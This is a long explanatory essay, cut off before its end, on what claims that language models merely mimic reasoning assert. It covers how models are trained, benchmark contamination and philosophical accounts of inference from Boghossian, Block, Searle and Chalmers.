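# What claims that language models only mimic reasoning actually assert

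## How language models work and where the charge of mimicry arose

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Since 2021, critics have argued that these systems parrot, that they match patterns, or that their thinking is an illusion. In this report, "mimicry charge" means any claim that a language model only imitates reasoning. Judging such a claim requires knowing how models produce their answers, which has changed since the first critics wrote.

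### Predicting the next token

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows a scheme that keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". For any stretch of text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

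If the text so far is "The cat", the model might, as an illustration, give "sat" a probability of 0.4, "was" 0.3 and "ran" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.2 over the rest of the vocabulary. A program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it picks "sat", the model runs again on "The cat sat" and might give "on" a probability of 0.6. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, uses the same sentence to point out that the network stays the same from one run to the next and only the text grows.

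The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

where the bar means "given". Early language models estimated such terms by counting. To get the probability of "sat" after "cat", one divided the number of times "cat sat" occurred in a body of text by the number of times "cat" occurred. The trouble, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, is that a sequence missing from the text gets a probability of zero, and the longer the sequence, the likelier it is to be missing.

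A neural network keeps no such table. During training it receives real text, and an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the token was "sat", the error is about 0.92 for a probability of 0.4 and about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters (its numerical settings, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion) to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

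The charge of mimicry starts from the fact that pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts what people wrote. But a good score doesn't show what the network computes to make its predictions. A model that correctly completes "4,817 + 2,356 =" may have memorized many similar sums, or it may have learned to add.

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

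### Chain of thought

A model that has to answer at once can do very little computation first. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* how much a model's answers can improve when it writes out its working first. They gave a model a solved problem about tennis balls, then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the solved problem included only the answer, the model replied 27. When it also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer.

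A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Prompting models to write these steps, without retraining them, more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models in the study on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Small models gained nothing from the method and wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

One likely reason for the gain is that each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the 3 is already there when the model adds 6, and a longer problem can use more runs of the network. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) also cites a mathematical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers that answer in a single step. The result concerns what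 the design permits, and a particular model may fall well short of it.

The language of imitation did not come only from critics. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" to "solution" because the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process". They meant this as a plain description of a useful technique.

### Training by reward

In 2022, the models that wrote out intermediate steps had still learned by predicting text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reward for correct answers, to write out long intermediate steps before answering. Kempt and Lavie count OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, as the first. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved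 12%.

OpenAI's announcement gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe four months later. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary next-token model and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code against a set of test cases. The training then went as follows:

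1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward according to whether the answer is correct. A further reward depends on layout, that is, on whether the steps and the answer stand between the right markers.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.
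4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more probable and those of below-average attempts less so.

Suppose, ignoring the layout reward, that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. The reward never depends on the content of the steps.

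During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer. It also began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions to copy at this stage. The company left them out because it believed that a model trained to imitate human solutions could not do better than those solutions.

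Reward training complicates the charge of mimicry because it makes a line of working more probable when it led to a correct answer, whether or not anyone would have written it. A reasoning model therefore no longer only imitates human text, but it still depends partly on imitation, since the attempts that the algorithm selects among initially come from a model that learned to predict human writing. The experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added thousands of training examples in a more human style for the main release, DeepSeek-R1.

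### Benchmarks and leaked questions

Most evidence on either side consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. GSM8K and the AIME both serve this purpose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes two other common benchmarks: MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, which has short programming problems.

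A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the questions are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data. Developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and it may include the benchmark's own files or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Some developers include test questions on purpose to raise a score. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations, which can reveal just as much.

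Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found a way to show that some models had memorized test questions. They gave base models, which have had next-token training but none of the later stages, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions of the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one programming problem it even reproduced the misspelling "examble". It reproduced 80% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers.

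The researchers then recomputed each model's scores, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91 to 17. The lower score may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, but the original score is now weak evidence of that ability. Two other models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, lost only about 1.5 points on average across 20 benchmarks, so high scores do not have to come from leaks of this kind. However, the method counts only near-verbatim copies and would miss exposure to paraphrases.

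Later stages of training may also leak test material. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on tasks with hidden grading rules. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given in the instructions. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A well-read musician could perhaps guess those ranges, but the results across all tasks are harder to explain by guessing. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor.

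When a test question has leaked into a model's training data, we would expect a correct answer whether the model reasons or recites. Such contamination therefore weakens the evidence against the mimicry charge without supporting the charge.

### Three statements of the charge

The best-known statement of the charge appears in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021), which described a language model as a system that strings together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), by a group mostly at Apple, altered grade-school mathematics problems and proposed that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by an Apple team that included four of the same researchers, reported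 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once puzzles pass a certain level of complexity.

Of these phrases, "stochastic parrot" spread most widely. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, begins with reports on Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, before the paper was presented. By January 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* was treating "stochastic parrot" as a name for AI in general.

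The three papers examined different models. Bender and colleagues listed models from BERT (dated 2019 in their table) to GPT-3 and Switch-C. Some of these, including BERT, fill in missing words using the context on both sides rather than writing by repeated next-token prediction. Their paper came out ten months before the chain-of-thought prompting paper and more than three years before o1. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly small ones with openly available parameters, along with GPT-4o and two early versions of o1. Shojaee and colleagues focused on reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

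Worry about contamination shaped both Apple studies. GSM8K is a single fixed test, so widely used that its questions could easily have entered training data. It had also become too easy. A month before the first Apple study, OpenAI wrote that GSM8K no longer distinguished the leading models. Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models on an older mathematics benchmark when both could write the same total amount of text. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead grew on the 2025 AIME. This could be because the newer problems required more reasoning or because the models had seen some of the older ones in training. Human contestants did better on the 2025 examination than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse, which suggests that some of the older problems had leaked. Unable to separate the two explanations, the researchers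 turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control.

The three papers also made different claims. Bender and colleagues, writing about the risks of ever larger models, argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has no access to what the words are about. Mirzadeh and colleagues offered a hypothesis about how models produce their answers. Shojaee and colleagues measured models' failures and the level of difficulty at which they begin.

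Later writers often cite the three together, as though each confirmed the others. Højer does so while arguing that language models do not reason, though he also remarks that the grounds of the disagreement are often unclear. Kempt and Lavie think that the parrot metaphor suited the early models but should be dropped now that reasoning models exist. The charge of mimicry combines a thesis about meaning, a guess about mechanism and a set of failure rates, and evidence against one of these may not count against the others. Each statement therefore has to be assessed separately, by asking what would have to be true of the models, or of reasoning itself, for it to be true.

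## Three different things the charge can assert

Anyone who says that a language model only mimics reasoning is claiming that its output looks like the work of someone who reasons, and that the model lacks something such a person has. Few people dispute the resemblance, but critics disagree about what is missing and often don't say what they think it is.

### The form of the charge

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, define mimicry in a way that makes the missing feature explicit. They wrote the definition for a debate about whether machines are conscious, but it applies more widely. It involves an original, a mimic and a receiver. The original has an observable trait that normally indicates some further feature, F, and the mimic has a similar trait because of how the receiver responds to the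 resemblance. For example, monarch butterflies are toxic (feature F), and predators avoid them because they treat the monarch's appearance as a sign of toxicity. Viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarchs because the resemblance makes predators avoid them too.

In the mimicry charge, the original is a person working through a problem, the mimic is a language model, and the receiver is whoever reads the answer. The observable trait is text that sets out steps and reaches a conclusion, and F is reasoning.

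Schwitzgebel and Pober don't require a mimic to deceive its receiver or to lack F. A parrot's owner knows that the voice is not human, and a viceroy might be toxic to some predators. They also allow that a language model might acquire internal states like ours because such states help it produce humanlike text. So if a language model is a mimic in their sense, its fluent output is poor evidence that it reasons, but it may still reason. A critic who says that it *only* mimics reasoning denies that F is present, and that claim needs a separate argument.

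The definition also requires a gap between the trait and F. If you copy a friend who is holding up three fingers, you are holding up three fingers too. But if three fingers are the sign of a club, copying the sign doesn't make you a member. Kempt and Lavie in effect treat reasoning like holding up fingers. In their view, a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects them is reasoning, even though it learned to do so by imitation. They grant that it lacks common sense and that its reasoning is brittle, but they don't think reasoning always requires understanding. Someone who thinks it does would treat reasoning more like membership in the club.

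### What counts as reasoning

Philosophers mostly discuss this question under the name "inference". *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) gives the example of a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. He has clearly reasoned, but philosophers disagree about what makes his thinking reasoning.

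On a thin definition, someone reasons if they move from some thoughts to another because of the content of those thoughts. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) discusses a view of this kind held by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. His example is the piping plover, a shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. The plover stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless, and Kornblith counts that as reasoning. Wright (2012) also describes inference in modest terms, as a movement of thought between propositions. He points out that people can infer things from a supposition, or even from a claim they think is false. This matters for language models because it is unclear whether they believe anything.

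Boghossian thinks a definition like Kornblith's is too broad. He imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man isn't drawing a conclusion.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum exclude this case in *Inferential Transitions* by requiring a logical rule. The man who thinks about the rain follows modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", whatever p and q are about. Someone who eats a banana every morning may come to think of yellow food whenever he thinks of tomorrow's breakfast, but this is an association and involves no rule. If he learns that bananas are really red and that he has been the victim of an elaborate prank, he will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. A mere association between bananas and yellow would fade only after enough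 experience of one without the other.

Inference in this sense need not be conscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p, then q" and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not do the same for p, as one would expect if the effect depended on the logic of the conditional and not just on the pairing of p and q.

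Under Boghossian's stricter Taking Condition, a thinker who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. This explains why nobody can simply infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but hardly anyone can see that without the proof. It is hard to say what "taking" is, though. If it is a belief that the conclusion follows, then a child who makes an inference while playing hide-and-seek must have the concept of one statement following from another. Applying the belief also seems to require a further inference, with its own taking, and so on. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we can understand inference without the condition, and that the condition can't account for everything we ordinarily think we know by inference.

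Suppose a language model receives the two premises about the rain and writes that the streets are wet. On Kornblith's definition, F is present if the model has internal states that represent rain and wet streets and the content of those states led to the answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also want a rule that works just as well on premises about space-time or tax law. Boghossian would ask whether the model took the premises to support the answer. He wouldn't consider this settled if the model cited the premises when asked for its reasons, because he thinks such a reply can be good evidence of a person's reasons but can't make them that person's reasons. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happens in the model and still disagree about whether it reasons.

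AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of reasoning either. Højer quotes a survey whose definition includes both the systematic use of rules and a looser approach based on "intuition, experience, and common sense".

### Substrate, mechanism and reliability

Whatever definition of reasoning a critic adopts, they can deny on any of three grounds that a language model meets it. Each ground is easiest to see by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect.

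A substrate claim is the claim that a system cannot reason because of what it is made of or physically lacks, whatever process it runs. If a silicon copy of a logician went through the same process as her brain, step for step, it would prove the same theorems and make the same mistakes. Anyone who said that she reasons and the copy doesn't would have to be relying on the difference in material, because there would be no other difference. John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet is the best-known expression of this idea.

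Much of the philosophical work on substrates concerns consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that conscious experience can arise in many kinds of physical material, while the critics they answer say humanlike consciousness might require our particular biology. Even if those critics are right, that wouldn't show the silicon logician can't reason, unless reasoning requires consciousness. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples of unconscious inference suggest that it doesn't.

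A mechanism claim is the claim that a system's answers come from a process too shallow to count as reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could illustrate such a process. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour, but it is too long for anyone to write. If the questioner had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 20 turns, the programmers would need about 10<sup>60</sup> replies, more than there are atoms in the Earth.

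The machine and the real aunt might give equally sensible answers, but Block credits the machine with "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it produces. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the games are not evidence that he is good at chess.

Block objects to how the machine works, not to what it is made of. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose minds work differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So he rules out one kind of process without insisting on any other. He admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a "richness" that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. Anyone who makes a mechanism claim about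 language models faces the same difficulty. The models are clearly not lookup tables of this kind, so the critic has to say how shallow a process has to be before it doesn't count as reasoning. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence does show in its linguistic behaviour. If that is right, a good enough conversation would show that the machine isn't intelligent without anyone looking inside it.

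A reliability claim is the claim that a system fails too often, or starts failing on problems that are too easy, to be credited with reasoning. Suppose a rested logician solves 95 problems out of 100, but only 60 after two nights without sleep. She still knows the methods and can correctly explain how to do each problem, but she drops a "not" or copies a line wrongly. These are execution errors, which are slips in carrying out a plan she can state. Hardly anyone would say that she has stopped reasoning.

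Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, give two reasons for agreeing. The first is that a bad inference is still an inference. A mathematics teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's work concludes that the student inferred badly, not that the student made no inference. The second, from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, is that a mind can have a rule built into it even if performance errors usually keep it from following that rule. Gottlieb and colleagues are answering the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who consider a system whose premises never support its conclusions. Stoljar and Zhang think it better to say that such a system doesn't think than to call it an extremely irrational thinker. They may be right about that extreme case, but it gives little support to a critic of a system that is right most of the time.

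Failures can still be good evidence of a shallow process. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests by other instructors. The tutor begins to suspect that he has memorized answers to questions she has used before. Her suspicion is reasonable because it explains both the successes and the failures. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the inference holds only if nothing else explains the failures equally well. If the student had taken the other tests with a fever, his failures would be much weaker evidence of memorization.

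### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator is extremely reliable, and it adds by a general method that works for any numbers that fit on its display, yet few people would say that it reasons. Some would say this is because of what it is made of, but there are other explanations. Boghossian excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their conclusions; if anyone is to blame, it is the designer or the user. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that rules of arithmetic are not rules of logic, since they apply only to numbers. On Block's account, the calculator might lack the richness he found missing from his own machine, because it can't learn or tackle a new kind of problem.

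If defenders of language models showed that a model follows general methods and seldom makes mistakes, they would have answered the usual claims about mechanism and reliability, but a critic could still put the model in the same class as the calculator. The critic would need a reason other than narrowness, though, because language models take on problems from almost any subject.

### "It does not reason, it matches patterns"

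Critics often give several grounds for the charge at once. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that language models reason as humans do because the models' inferences are not robust (a reliability claim), because those inferences depend on statistical pattern matching (a mechanism claim), and because the models have no body or social life (a substrate claim). Critics can use the sentence "It does not reason, it matches patterns" to make any of these claims.

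The speaker may mean that the model handles familiar problems but gets others wrong too often. This predicts a high error rate, so a low one would refute it, but only if the speaker has said which problems count and how many errors are too many. Højer suggests a way to measure part of this. Take every case in which a conclusion follows from its premises by a given rule, such as modus ponens, and find the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct conclusion. The shortfall from 1 measures how imperfectly the model follows the rule. If the lowest probability is 0.97, the shortfall is 0.03, and a critic who had set the limit at 0.05 would have to withdraw the claim for that model and that rule. Højer himself thinks such a result would show only that the model's output is stable, so his own objection can't be just about reliability.

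On the mechanism reading, the model relies on heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer on a limited range of inputs without following the general method. One such shortcut would be to add whenever a problem contains the word "more". This gives the correct answer, 7, for "Ann has 5 apples and buys 2 more". It also gives 7 for "Ann has 5 apples, 2 more than Bob. How many does Bob have?", where the correct answer is 3. This reading therefore predicts mistakes on problems where the shortcut and the general method give different answers. A model could score 95% overall and still fit this reading if the problems it missed were all like the one about Bob.

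Correct answers to many new problems of that kind would count strongly against this reading. They wouldn't strictly refute it, since Block's machine could in theory give them too, but a real model has limited room for stored answers. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, and GPT-3 has fewer than 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters. If a model of that size added nearly all of those pairs correctly, it couldn't be looking up each sum. To rule out subtler shortcuts, researchers would also have to find the steps of a general method inside the model and show that its answers depend on them.

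*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) explains some cases where models outperform people as overfitting to common patterns, but counts the models' errors as evidence that they don't reason. Counting the errors this way is fair if they occur where the supposed patterns would produce wrong answers. Otherwise, the critic is accepting failures as evidence while explaining away successes.

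Gottlieb and colleagues propose another test of mechanism, which is to ask what can change a system's habit of moving from one thought to another. If only conditioning can change it, and giving reasons can't, the habit is probably an association. They imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it predicts "furiously" after "sleep". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words seldom occur together, would break the link, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. In their view, training on human ratings works like a shock collar that teaches a dog to stay in the yard. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association.

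Gottlieb and colleagues' argument is weakest on conversation, which they admit is especially tricky to classify. If a user tells a chatbot that all the bananas in a story are red, it may describe the next banana as red without any retraining, which looks like a response to a reason. Their conclusion depends on their claim that changing a model's behaviour by chatting with it is not rational persuasion.

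Some philosophers would also reject the contrast between reasoning and matching patterns. Cameron Buckner, whose account Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, treats inference as a refined form of association. His example is a population of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack them in sandy riverbeds, where a giraffe can get stuck and is less able to kick. On his account, a lioness who attacks after seeing that the scene resembles earlier successful hunts has made an inference. If he is right, proving that a language model matches patterns would not show that it doesn't reason.

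Finally, the speaker may mean that a computer can only ever match patterns, however well it performs. This substrate reading implies nothing about test scores, and it would apply to the silicon logician even if she never made a mistake. Only an argument about whether the material matters could refute it. A critic may instead object that something specific is missing. Freire and colleagues point out that text-based models learn from the written traces of human life without taking part in it through a body. A critic who relies on that point would have to reconsider if a robot lived and worked among people, unlike one who objects to silicon itself.

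## The substrate claim and the comparison with simulated rain

The comparison with rain comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), an attack on what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things. His main example was a set of story-reading programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer that he didn't, although the story never says so.

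Near the end of the paper, Searle wonders why anyone would think that a simulation of understanding actually understands. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down, he writes, or a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". Applied to language models, the remark becomes a short argument:

1. A computer simulation of a process lacks that process's real effects.
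2. A language model simulates reasoning.
3. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

The thought behind the argument is the wetness intuition: simulated reasoning is no more reasoning than a simulated rainstorm is wet.

### Wetness and addition

Simulated rain lacks the effects of rain, but some simulations have the effects that matter. A phone app that simulates an abacus has no wooden beads, but if you slide the pictured beads to add 27 and 15, you get 42, as you would on a wooden abacus. The app is really adding, even though its beads are simulated. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same point about chess in an interview, Big Think's *Is consciousness more like chess or the weather?* He says that an algorithm that plays chess is actually playing chess, whereas nobody expects it to get wet or windy inside a simulated hurricane.

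So the argument about language models has a gap. If its opening premise covers every process, the abacus app is a counterexample. If it covers only some processes, the critic has to add that reasoning is one of them. Reasoning would then have to be like wetness, which is a physical effect, rather than like addition or chess, where carrying out the right steps is adding or playing. Searle's remark that confusing simulation with the real thing is the same mistake for pain, love, cognition, fires and rainstorms doesn't establish this, because whether cognition belongs on that list is the point in dispute.

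Searle did discuss addition elsewhere in the paper. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4", but he says it has no idea that "4" means 4. He grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities" but denies that it has intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, while the marks on a display are about numbers only because people read them that way. On this view, the abacus app adds as well as any abacus does, but a person thinking about 2 and 2 does something more. Searle argues that thinking requires intentionality and that running a program can't produce it. That is a serious position, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with rain.

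It is also unclear whether language models simulate reasoning the way a weather program simulates a storm. A weather program starts from equations for air and water and calculates how the storm would develop. Nobody built language models from equations for human thought. Searle used "simulation" loosely, for any program that turns the right inputs into the right outputs, and in that sense a pocket calculator simulates a clerk. "Simulation" also suggests pretence. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier between simulation in which someone pretends to do something and simulation that requires no pretence. Chatbots are the second kind, so calling them simulations doesn't settle whether they do what they simulate.

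### Causal powers

Searle supports his position with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He would understand an English story and answer by making inferences from what it said, but with the Chinese story he only matches shapes. The computer has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

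The contrast with English makes the thought experiment relevant to reasoning. Searle is saying that the man in the room doesn't infer anything from the story, although the answers look as though he did.

Searle attributes the understanding he has in English and lacks in Chinese to the causal powers of the brain. Cows make milk and plants make sugar because of their chemistry, and nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation or photosynthesis to produce either. Searle thinks understanding is just as likely to depend on biochemistry, so copying the organisation of a brain wouldn't be enough. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the man turns the right taps, Chinese answers come out at the other end, but Searle finds it absurd to think that the man and the pipes together understand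 Chinese.

He doesn't think intentionality requires a human brain, or even carbon. Martians might have it with brains made of different stuff, and he calls this an empirical question, like whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. So he needn't deny that the silicon logician thinks just because she is made of silicon. He denies only that running the right program would be enough to make her think.

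But Searle never says which causal powers matter or how to detect them. A chemist can test a white liquid for milk without knowing where it came from. In reasoning, the closest thing to milk is a conclusion that follows from its premises, and a computer can produce one, as when a program that simulates a mathematician prints a valid proof. This doesn't show that the program reasoned, since Block's machine with its stored conversations could print a proof too. The comparison with milk still doesn't identify what the computer fails to produce. Searle would say it is understanding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

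### Living bodies and conscious experience

*The Mythology Of Conscious AI* gives a more detailed reason for thinking that material matters. Seth argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between software and hardware. For instance, some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism, so a silicon part that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too. He also argues that experience arises from the brain's work of predicting and regulating the state of a living body, and that this work extends down to the chemistry of single cells.

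Seth then uses the comparison with rain, but he adds a condition that Searle left out. A computer simulation of X doesn't bring X into being, he writes, "unless X is a computational process". He argues that consciousness probably isn't one. He doesn't argue this about intelligence, which he describes as mainly about doing things, such as solving a crossword or assembling furniture, and he thinks it is reasonable to say that AI systems have some form of it. Solving a crossword normally takes some reasoning. So even if Seth is right, his argument gives little support to the claim that ChatGPT only mimics reasoning.

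Two other recent papers also use the comparison to discuss experience or understanding. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes a perfect simulation of a storm, down to the formation of water droplets, and notes that the code never gets wet. It uses the example to argue that a complete physical account of the brain would still not explain why pain feels like anything, though it also compares the case with Searle's point about understanding. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) repeats Searle's remark in a critique of computationalism, the theory that the mind is a kind of computation, and pairs it with his claim that following rules for handling symbols isn't the same as understanding them. Neither paper gives a separate reason to think that drawing a conclusion is like being wet.

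Someone could extend the comparison to reasoning by arguing that reasoning requires consciousness. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (2012) holds that a computer can simulate cognition but can't implement it, just as it can simulate a comet without creating one. Harnad ties cognition to feeling, so on his view whatever lacks feeling also lacks thought. Searle came to a related view. According to The New York Review of Books, a later book of his holds that all mental phenomena are actually or potentially conscious. The experiments on unconscious inference mentioned earlier don't refute this view, because the people in them might have become aware of the inferences they were making, which would make those inferences potentially conscious.

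Still, the claim needs an argument. Reasoning and consciousness occur together in people, but that doesn't mean they go together everywhere, as Seth points out about intelligence. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness. Where it does, he says, it depends on access consciousness, meaning that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. A machine could have that without feeling anything. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* similarly objects that anyone who concludes a chatbot can't really converse because it lacks consciousness has assumed that all real conversation requires consciousness.

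### Contact with the world

Some critics think that what language models lack is contact with the things that words are about. van Duijn and colleagues explain this with an example from Harnad's earlier work on what he called the symbol-grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never gets to a meaning unless some of the symbols connect to something outside language. (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story of an octopus applies the same idea to language models.)

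Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* applies this objection to reasoning. It contrasts contact with the world with patterns in text, and asks whether a language model's reasoning is only "the linguistic silhouette of reasoning". Kempt and Lavie discuss a more specific version by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that people reason from theories about what causes what. Such theories let us rule out impossible events and tell apart cases that look similar. For example, a ball falls out of an overturned cup if the cup is open, but stays inside if it is sealed. Descriptions of the two cases may differ by a single word, and Felin and Holweg would expect a system without causal theories to confuse them.

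This objection is better than the one about rain, but it is a different one. Weather forecasters feed their simulations measurements from real instruments, and the simulations still don't make anything wet. If contact with the world is what a language model lacks, cameras and robotic arms might supply it.

Searle considered that proposal and rejected it. He imagines the room inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he is still only matching shapes. A critic might hold that reasoning requires both the right biochemistry and contact with the world, but would have to argue for each separately. Anyone who thinks sensors would be enough has to reject Searle's account.

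Some reasoning also probably doesn't require contact with its subject matter. If all blickets are daxes and this is a blicket, you can work out that it is a dax, although nobody has ever seen a blicket. A critic can reply that you learned what "all" means by dealing with real objects. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people learn to reason, and the critic would need a further argument to show that nothing could acquire the ability in any other way.

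### Reasoning as a pattern of causes

The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that a simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane and explains why thinking might be different. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he calls the pattern of interactions among a system's parts, regardless of what they are made of, its "causal topology". A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern.

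For example, a lamp can be wired to two switches so that it lights only when both are on. If the wire is replaced with a pipe, the switches with taps and the lamp with a spout, water comes out only when both taps are open. The new system doesn't give light, so giving light is not an organizational invariant. But it still produces an output when, and only when, both inputs are on, so it is still what engineers call an "and" gate.

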